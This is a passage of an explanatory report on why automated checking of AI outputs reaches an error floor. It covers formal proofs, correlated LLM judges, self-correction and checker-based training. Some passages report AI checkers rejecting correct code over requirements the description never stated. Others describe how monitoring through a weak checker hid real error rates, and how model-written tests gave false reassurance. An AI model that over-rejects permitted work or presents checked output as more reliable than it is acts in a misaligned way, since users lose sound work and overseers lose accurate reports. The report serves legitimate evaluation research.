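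Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against treating differences between people's labels as noise, since the usual practice assumes that there is one true label. If a joke offends one group and amuses another, the average rating describes neither group. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges this difficulty. A model that passes the test has preserved the signal that the raters share, so anyone who wants to represent different groups should run the test separately for each group. When raters hardly agree, passing doesn't show that the labels are meaningful.

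Separating noise from real differences takes more data than most studies collect. Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error rate for classifying emotion in short texts, each labeled by only three or four people. With seven categories, the estimate ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. The only claim that held up under all his checks was that at least about a third of a typical classifier's errors were unavoidable for anyone predicting those raters' labels from the text alone.

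Reporting the distribution of labels can preserve people's disagreement, for instance by showing that 60% chose one label, 30% another and 10% a third. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) scores a panel of LLM judges by how closely its votes match such a distribution. Reporting a distribution suits research and measurement, but a system that must send or block a message can't act on one until somebody decides how large a minority must be to count.

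The alternative is to set a rule for whose view decides. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for legal answers, observes that a rubric settles in advance what counts as good work and who is accountable for that choice. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a detailed rubric for health advice raised a judge's agreement with six medical experts from 0.29 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

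A rule gives the checker a definite standard, but people who disagree with the rule will still dislike the result. If the college assistant's developers decided that every student should see the grant information, a checker could enforce that rule without error, but 80% of the users would still prefer the answer without the grant information.

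## What tests and formal proofs leave unchecked

A language model applying even a clear rule, such as one that every student should see the grant information, may misjudge an answer or change its verdict on a second run. Tests and proof checkers are the strongest automated checkers because they don't rely on a model's judgement, which a confident tone or a plausible explanation can sway. But somebody still has to choose the expected result or write the statement to be proved, and if either is wrong, the checker will apply it just as strictly.

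### Where the expected result comes from

Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. An oracle is a source used to determine the right result. Sometimes one is easy to find. An engineer testing a file-compression program, for example, can decompress the output and compare it with the original. But usually the oracle is a person or a document. Zietsman, citing *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, writes that a complete oracle is impossible for most real software because no specification can give the right output for every input in every context.

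When the same model writes the code and the tests, its reading of the request determines what counts as correct in both. Suppose a model applies the 20M budget limit in the film request to horror films as well as thrillers. It writes a query that limits both genres, then a test that checks whether the query leaves out an invented 80M horror film. The test passes, but for the 30% of users who wanted every horror film, this is false reassurance because the code and the test are wrong in the same way. More tests based on the same reading would pass too.

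Some agents in TiGanEval wrote tests that repeated their own misunderstanding of the owner's complaint. Zietsman also cites *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that model-written tests mostly check for the mistakes models tend to make and neglect the more varied mistakes of human programmers.

A formal specification can also copy the code it is meant to check. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, gave models 110 small programs, each with a short description and human-written tests. The models had to add formal conditions and whatever else a verifier needed to prove that the code met them. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 working together, the conditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 programs. For the other four, the conditions matched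 the code but not the description. One description required a non-empty list, but the model left out that requirement because the code handled an empty list safely. The omission did no harm there, but a specification copied from faulty code would include the fault.

One of the programs searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude wrote a specification with two conditions: if the result is −1, the value is absent, and if the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position. A program that always returned −5 would satisfy both. The verifier accepted the real code because it met both conditions, but a test failed. In this system, the verifier must prove each test's expected result from the specification alone. It could not prove that a search for 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 returns position 1 (counting from 0), because the specification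 also allowed −5. Faria and colleagues found seven such cases among 165 failed attempts.

In another attempt, Claude's conditions were too strict. They required the first position at which the value occurs, although the description allowed any. The ordinary tests passed because the first position is one of the acceptable answers. A test that was supposed to fail revealed the mistake, because the verifier proved its claim that a search for 3 in the same list always returns position 0. With feedback from tests like this, Claude corrected all four faulty specifications. Unintended requirements cause false rejects, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks also found.

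The people who wrote these tests knew what the programs were for. The descriptions also stated the programs' purpose, so a careful checker could have caught the same mistakes. For the film request, only a test from the user would help.

### Yin's levels of verification

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes Verification Autonomy Levels, a scale for comparing checkers. A checker's level depends on where its standard comes from and what a pass guarantees.

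| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | The output fits the rules |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as known answers or measurements | The proposed answers are right |
| L3 | One property in a form that a program can always decide | No answer is missing, for that property |
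| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, throughout the domain |
| L5 | A universal checker | Everything, which is impossible |

Unlike an L2 check, which confirms an answer, an L3 check shows that there are no others. Suppose a model has to solve *x*² = 2*x* and answers 2. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, so the answer passes, but 0 is also a solution. Substitution can't reveal this because it tests only the values that the model proposed. A program that computes the full set of solutions and compares it with the answer would find the omission without outside context, since the equation determines both solutions. A model in Yin's experiments made this kind of mistake, answering 2 when the correct answer was 0 and 2, and its answer passed the substitution check.

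Yin argues that claims about the world, such as medical diagnoses, can't go above L2, because no procedure can show that a doctor has considered every possible cause. A formal rule can be complete only for the inputs it covers.

Different claims within one system can be at different levels. Yin discusses a system in which a model translates each step of its reasoning into a formal statement and a proof checker verifies the proofs. The proofs are at L4, but the statements are at L0 because the model wrote them and nothing checked them, so the result is only as trustworthy as the model's translation.

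In Yin's system, a model split mathematics problems into parts, and a checker that had passed all 42 of its own tests verified the results. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model working alone solved all 20 each time. The model had sometimes split a problem wrongly, so the checker verified answers to the wrong questions. Yin also tested whether information about data types would help with programming, but the model solved all 164 problems in a standard benchmark, and six harder ones, without it. Because the model already had perfect scores without help, neither experiment could have shown an improvement.

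Yin presents the scale as a conceptual contribution, and there is little evidence for it so far. The experiments used one family of models, and nobody has tested whether human raters would assign the same levels. Yin also says that a level does not measure reliability, and an L2 check can be more accurate than an L3 check. The scale is still useful for finding the part of a system where nobody has checked the standard.

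### Defects that executable specifications miss

Zietsman sorts the defects that get past executable specifications, meaning tests and other requirements that a computer can run, into five categories.

| Category | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A. Nobody has written the requirement yet | An untested boundary case | More thorough specifications |
| B. Specifying every case would cost too much | All combinations of many settings | Automatically generated inputs, and review by a different kind of model |
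| C. The defect depends on the running system | Behaviour when part of a network fails | Monitoring in use |
| D. The defect is in the code's structure | Two parts that depend on each other but shouldn't | Automatic rules about structure, then AI review |
| E. The specification is wrong | Software that matches its specification but not its users' needs | User testing and observation of real use |

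Zietsman calls the list novel and untested, and says its boundaries may be blurred. The list also doesn't separate errors caused by missing context from those caused by weak checking. An untested boundary case may be obvious from the request, or it may depend on a rule that only people in the trade know. A network failure can be impossible to foresee from the code, but monitoring reveals it once the software is running. Wrong specifications are the clearest source of an error floor, because output that contains the mistake passes every check against the specification.

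Zietsman uses "residual" for defects that specifications miss, and considers finding them the proper job of AI review. The term "residual error rate" uses the word in almost the opposite sense, for the errors that remain after all automatic checks, including any AI review.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, software can now check proofs too long for anyone to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 person-years of work. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. As formal proofs become faster to produce, more of the human work is making sure they prove the intended theorem.

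Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

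Every Lean proof must pass the *kernel*, a small program that checks each step. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the kernel accepted every one. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof added no assumptions of its own. The copy of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, matched the official one byte for byte. An altered library could have defined the zeta function differently while the theorem looked the same.

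A kernel can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models helped people find several in 2026. More checking can deal with this kind of error. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

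None of these checks could show that the theorem is the one mathematicians call the Riemann hypothesis. To check this, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file exactly, so the remaining question was whether Mathlib's statement was right.

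Before the proof existed, Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit it. They had also used the library's definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classic result about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

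Alpöge's release also proves related statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a line-by-line guide, notes that three of these statements were not in Mathlib, so they needed a fresh reading. Two of the three use a strict inequality to exclude zeros that the hypothesis does not cover, and would have been false with a slightly looser one.

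### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, because a valid proof of the easier statement can pass for a solution to the real problem. A false statement has no proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean, these numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

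*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, begun at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 formal statements of mathematical problems and supporting facts. In an audit of 100 of these statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, at least 14 did not match their source. Seven had small changes that left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could have led a checker to accept a proof that did not settle the original problem.

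Contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements across the whole collection. In 83% of these, the original text was clear and the error was in the translation into Lean, so a checker with both versions could in principle find it. In the rest, the text left a convention unstated or was itself wrong. These errors are harder to notice, so they may make up a larger share of the errors not yet found.

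The collection's maintainers require human review of every new statement and use proof software to look for mistakes. When the software proves or disproves an open conjecture, it is usually because the statement is faulty. Baez describes one such case, problem 480 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, found a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formal version.

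In November 2025, Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 from the DeepMind collection. This version included an extra assumption by mistake, but the proof didn't use it, so the error did no harm. However, Erdős had asked two versions of the question. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, confirmed that the proof was correct but said that it solved the easier version. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, which Erdős and three co-authors had posed in a 1996 paper.

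Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question both times and written it down wrongly. On the other hand, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but whether Aristotle answered the question Erdős had in mind depends on context that may no longer exist. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

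A reader can also overestimate what a proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw checked code with a paper might easily have assumed so.

### Why mathematics comes close to having no floor

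The Riemann hypothesis means the same thing to everybody, because its statement is short and public and mathematicians have discussed it since 1859. Any number theorist who learns to read Lean can compare the formal version with the textbook one, so there is only a very small chance that all of them have missed a difference.

Some mathematical statements are much harder to check than others. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's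 system proved it, because a definition that described the wrong group would probably leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false.

A mistake in a mathematical definition is likely to make a theorem false, which helps expose the mistake. Requirements at work rarely have this protection, because leaving one out usually makes a program easier to verify. If the owner of an online shop asks for a module that retries payments, a proof that it retries them is valid even if customers pay twice. A few people may each know part of what a company's billing system should do, and the rules may change before anyone writes them down. Even if a model could easily prove that the code met a formal specification, someone who knew the business would still have to check the specification for missing requirements.

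## Why adding more checkers stops helping

A team that can't write a complete specification might instead run several checkers and release only the outputs that pass all of them. An extra checker helps only if it catches errors that the others miss, and checkers tend to miss the same errors.

### If checkers made independent mistakes

In the best case, according to Aksu's Odds Law, each check multiplies the odds that an output is right by a fixed factor. The checker in the first section's example accepted 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so its factor is 95 / 20, or 4.75. The generator was right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. One check raises the odds to about 43 to 1, two to about 203 to 1, and three to about 965 to 1.

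The residual error rate therefore falls from 10% to 2.3%, then 0.5%, then 0.1%. Eight checks would bring it below one in a million but would also reject about a third of the correct outputs. Because the error rate falls exponentially, a team could reach almost any target with a modest number of mediocre checkers, as long as each one accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

The calculation assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent, meaning that a wrong output that passes one checker is no more likely than any other wrong output to pass the next. Aksu shows that shared causes of error can limit what a vote among several solvers achieves, but leaves open how partly shared mistakes affect a series of checks.

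### Errors that survive the early checks

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, addresses that open problem by modeling each wrong output as having its own probability of passing a check. Subtle errors are more likely to pass than obvious ones.

Each check leaves a group of errors that is harder to catch than the one before. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors, 75 obvious and 25 subtle, and each check misses 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. The first check misses about 30 errors, of which 22 or 23 are subtle. If the second check also missed 30%, only 9 errors would remain, but it misses about 21 because most of the errors it receives are subtle. A third check misses about 18 of those 21.

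In this example, enough checks would catch even the subtle errors. If some errors pass every check, there is a ceiling on how much checking can help. Let *p* be the share of outputs that were right before any check (in the first section's formula, *p* was the share that were wrong), and let *b* be the share of wrong outputs that pass every check. Suppose the checkers never reject a right output.

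All the right outputs then get through any number of checks, and they make up *p* of the original total. The wrong outputs make up 1 − *p*, and a share *b* of them also gets through every time, which is (1 − *p*)*b* of the total. Further checks eventually catch all the other wrong outputs. What remains is *p* + (1 − *p*)*b* of the original total, so the share of released outputs that are right can't exceed

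*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, this is 0.9 / 0.92, or 97.8%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the checkers eventually release 900 right ones and 20 wrong ones, however many checkers there are. If those 20 are the same ones that got past the single checker in the earlier example, the checkers after the first catch no more errors.

Han also calculates how misleading it can be to assume that checks are independent when no error passes every time. In his example, the generator is right half the time, and each check passes 30% of wrong outputs on average. Two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always match.

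| Number of checks | Reliability if mistakes were independent | Reliability with correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the error rate is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Adding five more cuts it only from 4.7% to 1.8%, whereas five more independent checks would cut it by a factor of about 400.

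Those figures assume that checks never reject a right output. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts on average 67% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, but fewer right outputs than wrong ones pass nearly every time. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because the later checks remove right outputs faster than they remove the remaining wrong ones.

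Han tested his method only on synthetic data. From eight verdicts on each output, it predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, when the true value was 95.3%. But the data came from the same model that the method assumes, so the test shows only that the estimates work if checkers behave as the model assumes. The ceiling is also hard to estimate. With only five verdicts per output, Han could hardly tell errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, although the ceiling was 91% in the first case and 100% in the second.

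### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether using models from different companies avoids shared mistakes. The nine models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their majority.

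If the judges had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The vote was actually right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

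*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were already worth almost 2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 29 of these, they all gave the same wrong label. No way of counting votes could identify those 29, because the votes were also unanimous on the 290 pairs that all nine judges labeled correctly. Kohli also tried other established methods, including weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

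Models from different companies were hardly more independent than models from the same company. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

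Some of these errors may be legitimate disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the human labellers. But such disagreements can't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of labellers agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses with fixed right answers, they were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel scored 92.7%, lower than the best judge's 95.5%.

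### Models that check their own work

A generator and a checker have the most in common when they are the same model. Early studies of self-review were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because it often switched from a right answer to a wrong one that looked relevant.

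Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-review, but their systems used the true answer to decide when to stop, so right answers were not revised. When Huang and colleagues used the true answer in the same way, GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense questions rose to 89.7%. They also found that extra answers can be more useful than criticism. With nine responses per mathematics problem, a majority vote scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0%.

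*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar problem when GPT-4 checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, map-colouring problems and planning tasks. In most of these areas, GPT-4 rejected so many valid solutions that its results got worse. An exact external checker improved the results greatly. Most of that gain remained even when the system just asked the same question again until the checker accepted an answer, so GPT-4 benefited mainly from reliable verdicts rather than detailed criticism.

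More recent models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-review without outside feedback and found that, averaged across five models, it improved results on every benchmark. The gain depended heavily on the task. The table compares logic puzzles, where a model must set each variable to true or false to satisfy a formula, with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It gives the share of all answers that the review corrected or spoiled.

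| Model | Puzzles: corrected | Puzzles: spoiled | Expert questions: corrected | Expert questions: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on puzzles, 2.5 on questions) | 3.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

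On the puzzles, self-review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made very few right answers wrong. Finding a solution is hard, but a model can check one by substituting it into the formula. The expert questions can't be checked this way, and Gemini Pro made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected. In a word game where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse than before.

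The overall gains are real, but they don't show that criticism caused them. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote over several fresh answers would have produced equal gains. That comparison had counted against debate in 2023.

Models may also overlook an error because it is in their own output. Han cites *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of such errors, though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. The models had the information they needed in both cases, so missing context does not explain these failures.

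### Better generators make subtler errors

As generators improve, they make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are harder for a given checker to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then check one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the gap was not simply due to the stronger model making its errors on harder problems.

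Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other mistakes visible on the surface. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found the same pattern within one family of models. Its checker, GPT-4o mini, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from a model 28 times its size.

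Stronger models may also find their own errors harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Stav and colleagues' results support this only in part. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini Pro corrected 9% of its wrong answers while the other four models corrected 14–24%, but on the logic puzzles Gemini Pro corrected all its wrong answers.

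A better generator is still worth having, even when checking its work gains very little. Suppose that the weak model in Zhou and colleagues' example is wrong 40% of the time and the strong one 10% of the time, and that the checker never rejects a right answer. Checking would reduce the weak model's error rate to about 18% and the strong model's to about 8%.

### When a checker looks too hard

A designer might try to catch subtle errors by asking the checker for a more thorough review. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested how this affects correct outputs. They gave models a description of a short program along with correct code, and asked whether the code met the description. On one set of problems, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, 22.0% when it also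 had to explain its verdict, and 11.0% when it had to explain any fault and fix it.

Another detailed prompt asked GPT-4o to summarise what the description required and what the code did, then compare the two. With this prompt, it accepted 85.4% of the correct programs, so length alone was not the cause. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for a fix leads a model to treat the code as faulty. However, this experiment included no faulty code, so a prompt that made the model approve everything would have scored 100%.

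Their later paper, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), adds faulty versions of the programs, so it measures both kinds of mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same set of 164 problems, the prompt that asked for explanations and fixes reduced false accepts from 2.4% to 0.6% and raised false rejects from 26.2% to 36.0%. With that prompt, the model caught three more faulty programs and rejected 16 more correct ones.

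The tradeoff looks worse when most programs are correct. If 100 of 1,000 programs were faulty, the same rates would mean catching about two more faulty programs and rejecting about 88 more correct ones. This may be worthwhile if a fault could injure someone, but for ordinary software it would probably waste more time than it saved.

Jin and Chen also sorted five models' stated reasons for rejecting correct code. In 48% of cases, the stated reason was that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which the code would fail. In 14%, the reason was a requirement that the description did not contain. If a description appears incomplete, a checker may guess at what is missing, but it still lacks the actual fact.

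Checkers also reject correct answers because they can't solve the problem themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often wrote their own solution and compared the generator's answer with it. In 39% of the false rejects the researchers examined on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake.

### Training a model on what its checker accepts

A checker's blind spots can also affect the generator if developers use the checker's verdicts to train it. Rajput and colleagues studied a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers each question and a checker either accepts the answer or passes the question to an expensive model. The expensive model's answers can then serve as training examples for the cheap one. In theory, the cheap model should improve with each round and need the expensive model less often.

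But the checker never sends back the errors it accepts, so no training example corrects them directly. Rajput and colleagues therefore predict that the error rate among delivered answers will settle near a floor equal to the cheap model's initial error rate times the share of its errors that the checker accepts. If the developers also train the cheap model on its own accepted answers, some of those answers will be wrong, and training will reinforce the errors. The error rate should then settle higher, possibly above the floor.

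A simulation tested this with a simple classifier instead of a language model. The classifier was initially wrong on 44% of items, and the checker accepted 76% of those errors, which gives a predicted error floor of 33%. After eight rounds of training, the error rate among delivered answers was 25% when the classifier trained only on corrections and 30% when it also trained on accepted answers. Both rates were below the predicted floor because learning from the corrected errors also fixed some of the accepted ones. With a perfect checker, the error rate fell to zero.

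Rajput and colleagues could not measure the floor with real language models, because training on corrections made the cheap model worse. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, between 14% and 32% of delivered answers were wrong, depending on the round. The checker's estimate stayed near 3% throughout, so anyone monitoring the system through it would have missed the problem. They trained the model only once, so the exact error rates might differ in another run, but the gap is large.

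The prediction is about what training can achieve with one fixed checker. A better checker with the same evidence could have caught these mathematical errors, so the predicted limit is not an error floor in this report's sense.

### Which blind spots another checker can remove

Han's ceiling depends on how many errors fool every checker, but not on why they do. To raise it, he recommends changing the model family, the type of check or the source of evidence, which address different causes of these errors going undetected.

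If the checker lacks skill, a stronger one can help. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a model's wrong answers, while two stronger checkers accepted 5–9%. One of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies it rejected roughly one right answer in seven. It still separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the weaker checker did with the same evidence.

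If the checkers share a gap in their training, a different kind of checker can help. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, four checkers with unrelated blind spots reduced the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Kohli's results suggest that a model from another company often won't be different enough, but running the code or substituting an answer into an equation can expose errors that a panel of models overlooks. The medical coding rule that all four of Zietsman's reviewers missed is in published guidelines, so a checker trained to apply it could catch the mistake.

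None of this helps when the missing fact is outside the evidence. If the checkers accept the film query that limits both genres, *p* is 0.7 and *b* is 1, so the ceiling is 70% regardless of the number of checkers.

A real system is likely to have both kinds of blind spot. In the example with a ceiling of 97.8%, 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs passed every checker. Suppose 12 passed because the checkers had similar training, and 8 because nobody had told the system what the user meant. A well-chosen new checker might catch all 12, which would leave 8 errors among 908 released outputs, or 0.9%. Catching any of those 8 without also rejecting correct outputs would require new evidence, such as the user's answer to a question.

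## How to tell a true floor from a weak checker

The 12 and the 8 in that example are made up. A team that runs a real system usually knows only that its error rate has stopped falling. The cause may be missing context, or checkers that are too weak or too similar. The outputs may also be fine and the labels used to score them wrong, in which case the measured error rate will stay high until somebody corrects the labels.

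### Changing one thing at a time

A two-step test can separate missing context from weak checking. A team starts with a fixed set of outputs that people who know the truth have labelled right or wrong, and lists the wrong ones that the current checker accepts. It then switches to a stronger checker with the same evidence. Any error this checker catches was not part of the floor. Next, the team returns to the original checker and adds context, such as the project's files or the user's answer to a question. Errors that the checker catches only with the added context, and that the stronger checker missed, were due to missing context.

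For the film request, a stronger checker would still accept the query that limits both genres. The original checker could reject that query if its input also stated that the user wanted every horror film. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such added context on generators instead of checkers by comparing full and partial instructions.

The team should also test a stronger checker and the added context together, and count false rejects in every test. In the double-charge case, a weak checker might have the request logs but fail to infer the error from them. If only a strong checker with the logs catches the error, the logs were still necessary, because the strong checker missed it without them.

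The test is more reliable for showing that an error is not part of the floor than for showing that it is. If a stronger checker misses an error, an even better one might still find it from the same evidence. Added context may only have made the error easier to see. One safeguard is to give a human expert only the original evidence. If the expert can find the error, a better checker could too.

### Tracing errors in a fact-checker

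In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence but kept the claims and the model the same. Their fact-checker searches a collection of documents, selects up to eight passages, and asks a language model whether the passages support the claim, refute it, conflict, or don't give enough information.

The system checked 293 claims twice. The first time, it searched small collections that held only the evidence human annotators had recorded. The second time, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for claims from the wider web, a large archive of web pages. The table shows where errors arose on the claims with recorded evidence.

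| What happened to the recorded evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not all in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find all of it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but did not pass all of it to the model | 2 | 3 |
| The model received all of it, and the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed for technical reasons | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

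With the small collections, the model had all the recorded evidence in 56 of the 62 errors, so more searching would not have helped. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" although the evidence was complete and the claim had a definite answer. The model gave that answer in 15 of them, but in the other 18 it had reached a verdict and one of the system's fixed rules overturned it. One rule required an extra check of any claim that reported someone's words, and "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the system treated "states" as a verb. A team that looked only at the final scores might have bought a stronger model instead of fixing a few lines of code.

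The 37 errors in the first row of the table seem to come from missing context, but the comparison doesn't prove it. All 37 concerned claims from the wider web for which the archive lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited. The system got 23 of the 60 such claims right (38%), and it did no better when the archive held every cited page, getting 13 of 39 right (33%). Other pages may have contained the same facts, and the search could miss a page that was in the archive.

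The Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" show how labels can make errors hard to interpret. The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections and only 14 with all of Wikipedia, so more evidence seemed to make it worse. Almost all the new errors were verdicts of true or false. The system may have been overconfident, or it may have found real evidence that the annotators had missed. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check which.

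They also gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families, which resembles the first step of the test. On 26 of 215 claims with a definite answer, at least seven of the models ended up with "not enough information", either as their own answer or because a fixed rule changed their verdict. The evidence may have been insufficient, or the models may have demanded stronger proof than the annotators did. Nobody had traced whether the evidence was complete in this experiment.

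*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares the evidence models chose with the answers they gave when they received evidence marked by people. HealthFC was the only one of five data sets where the study could attribute most errors to missing evidence that the models were able to use. On three of the others, the models had usually found the right passages but misread them or were misled by other passages.

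### What can spoil the test

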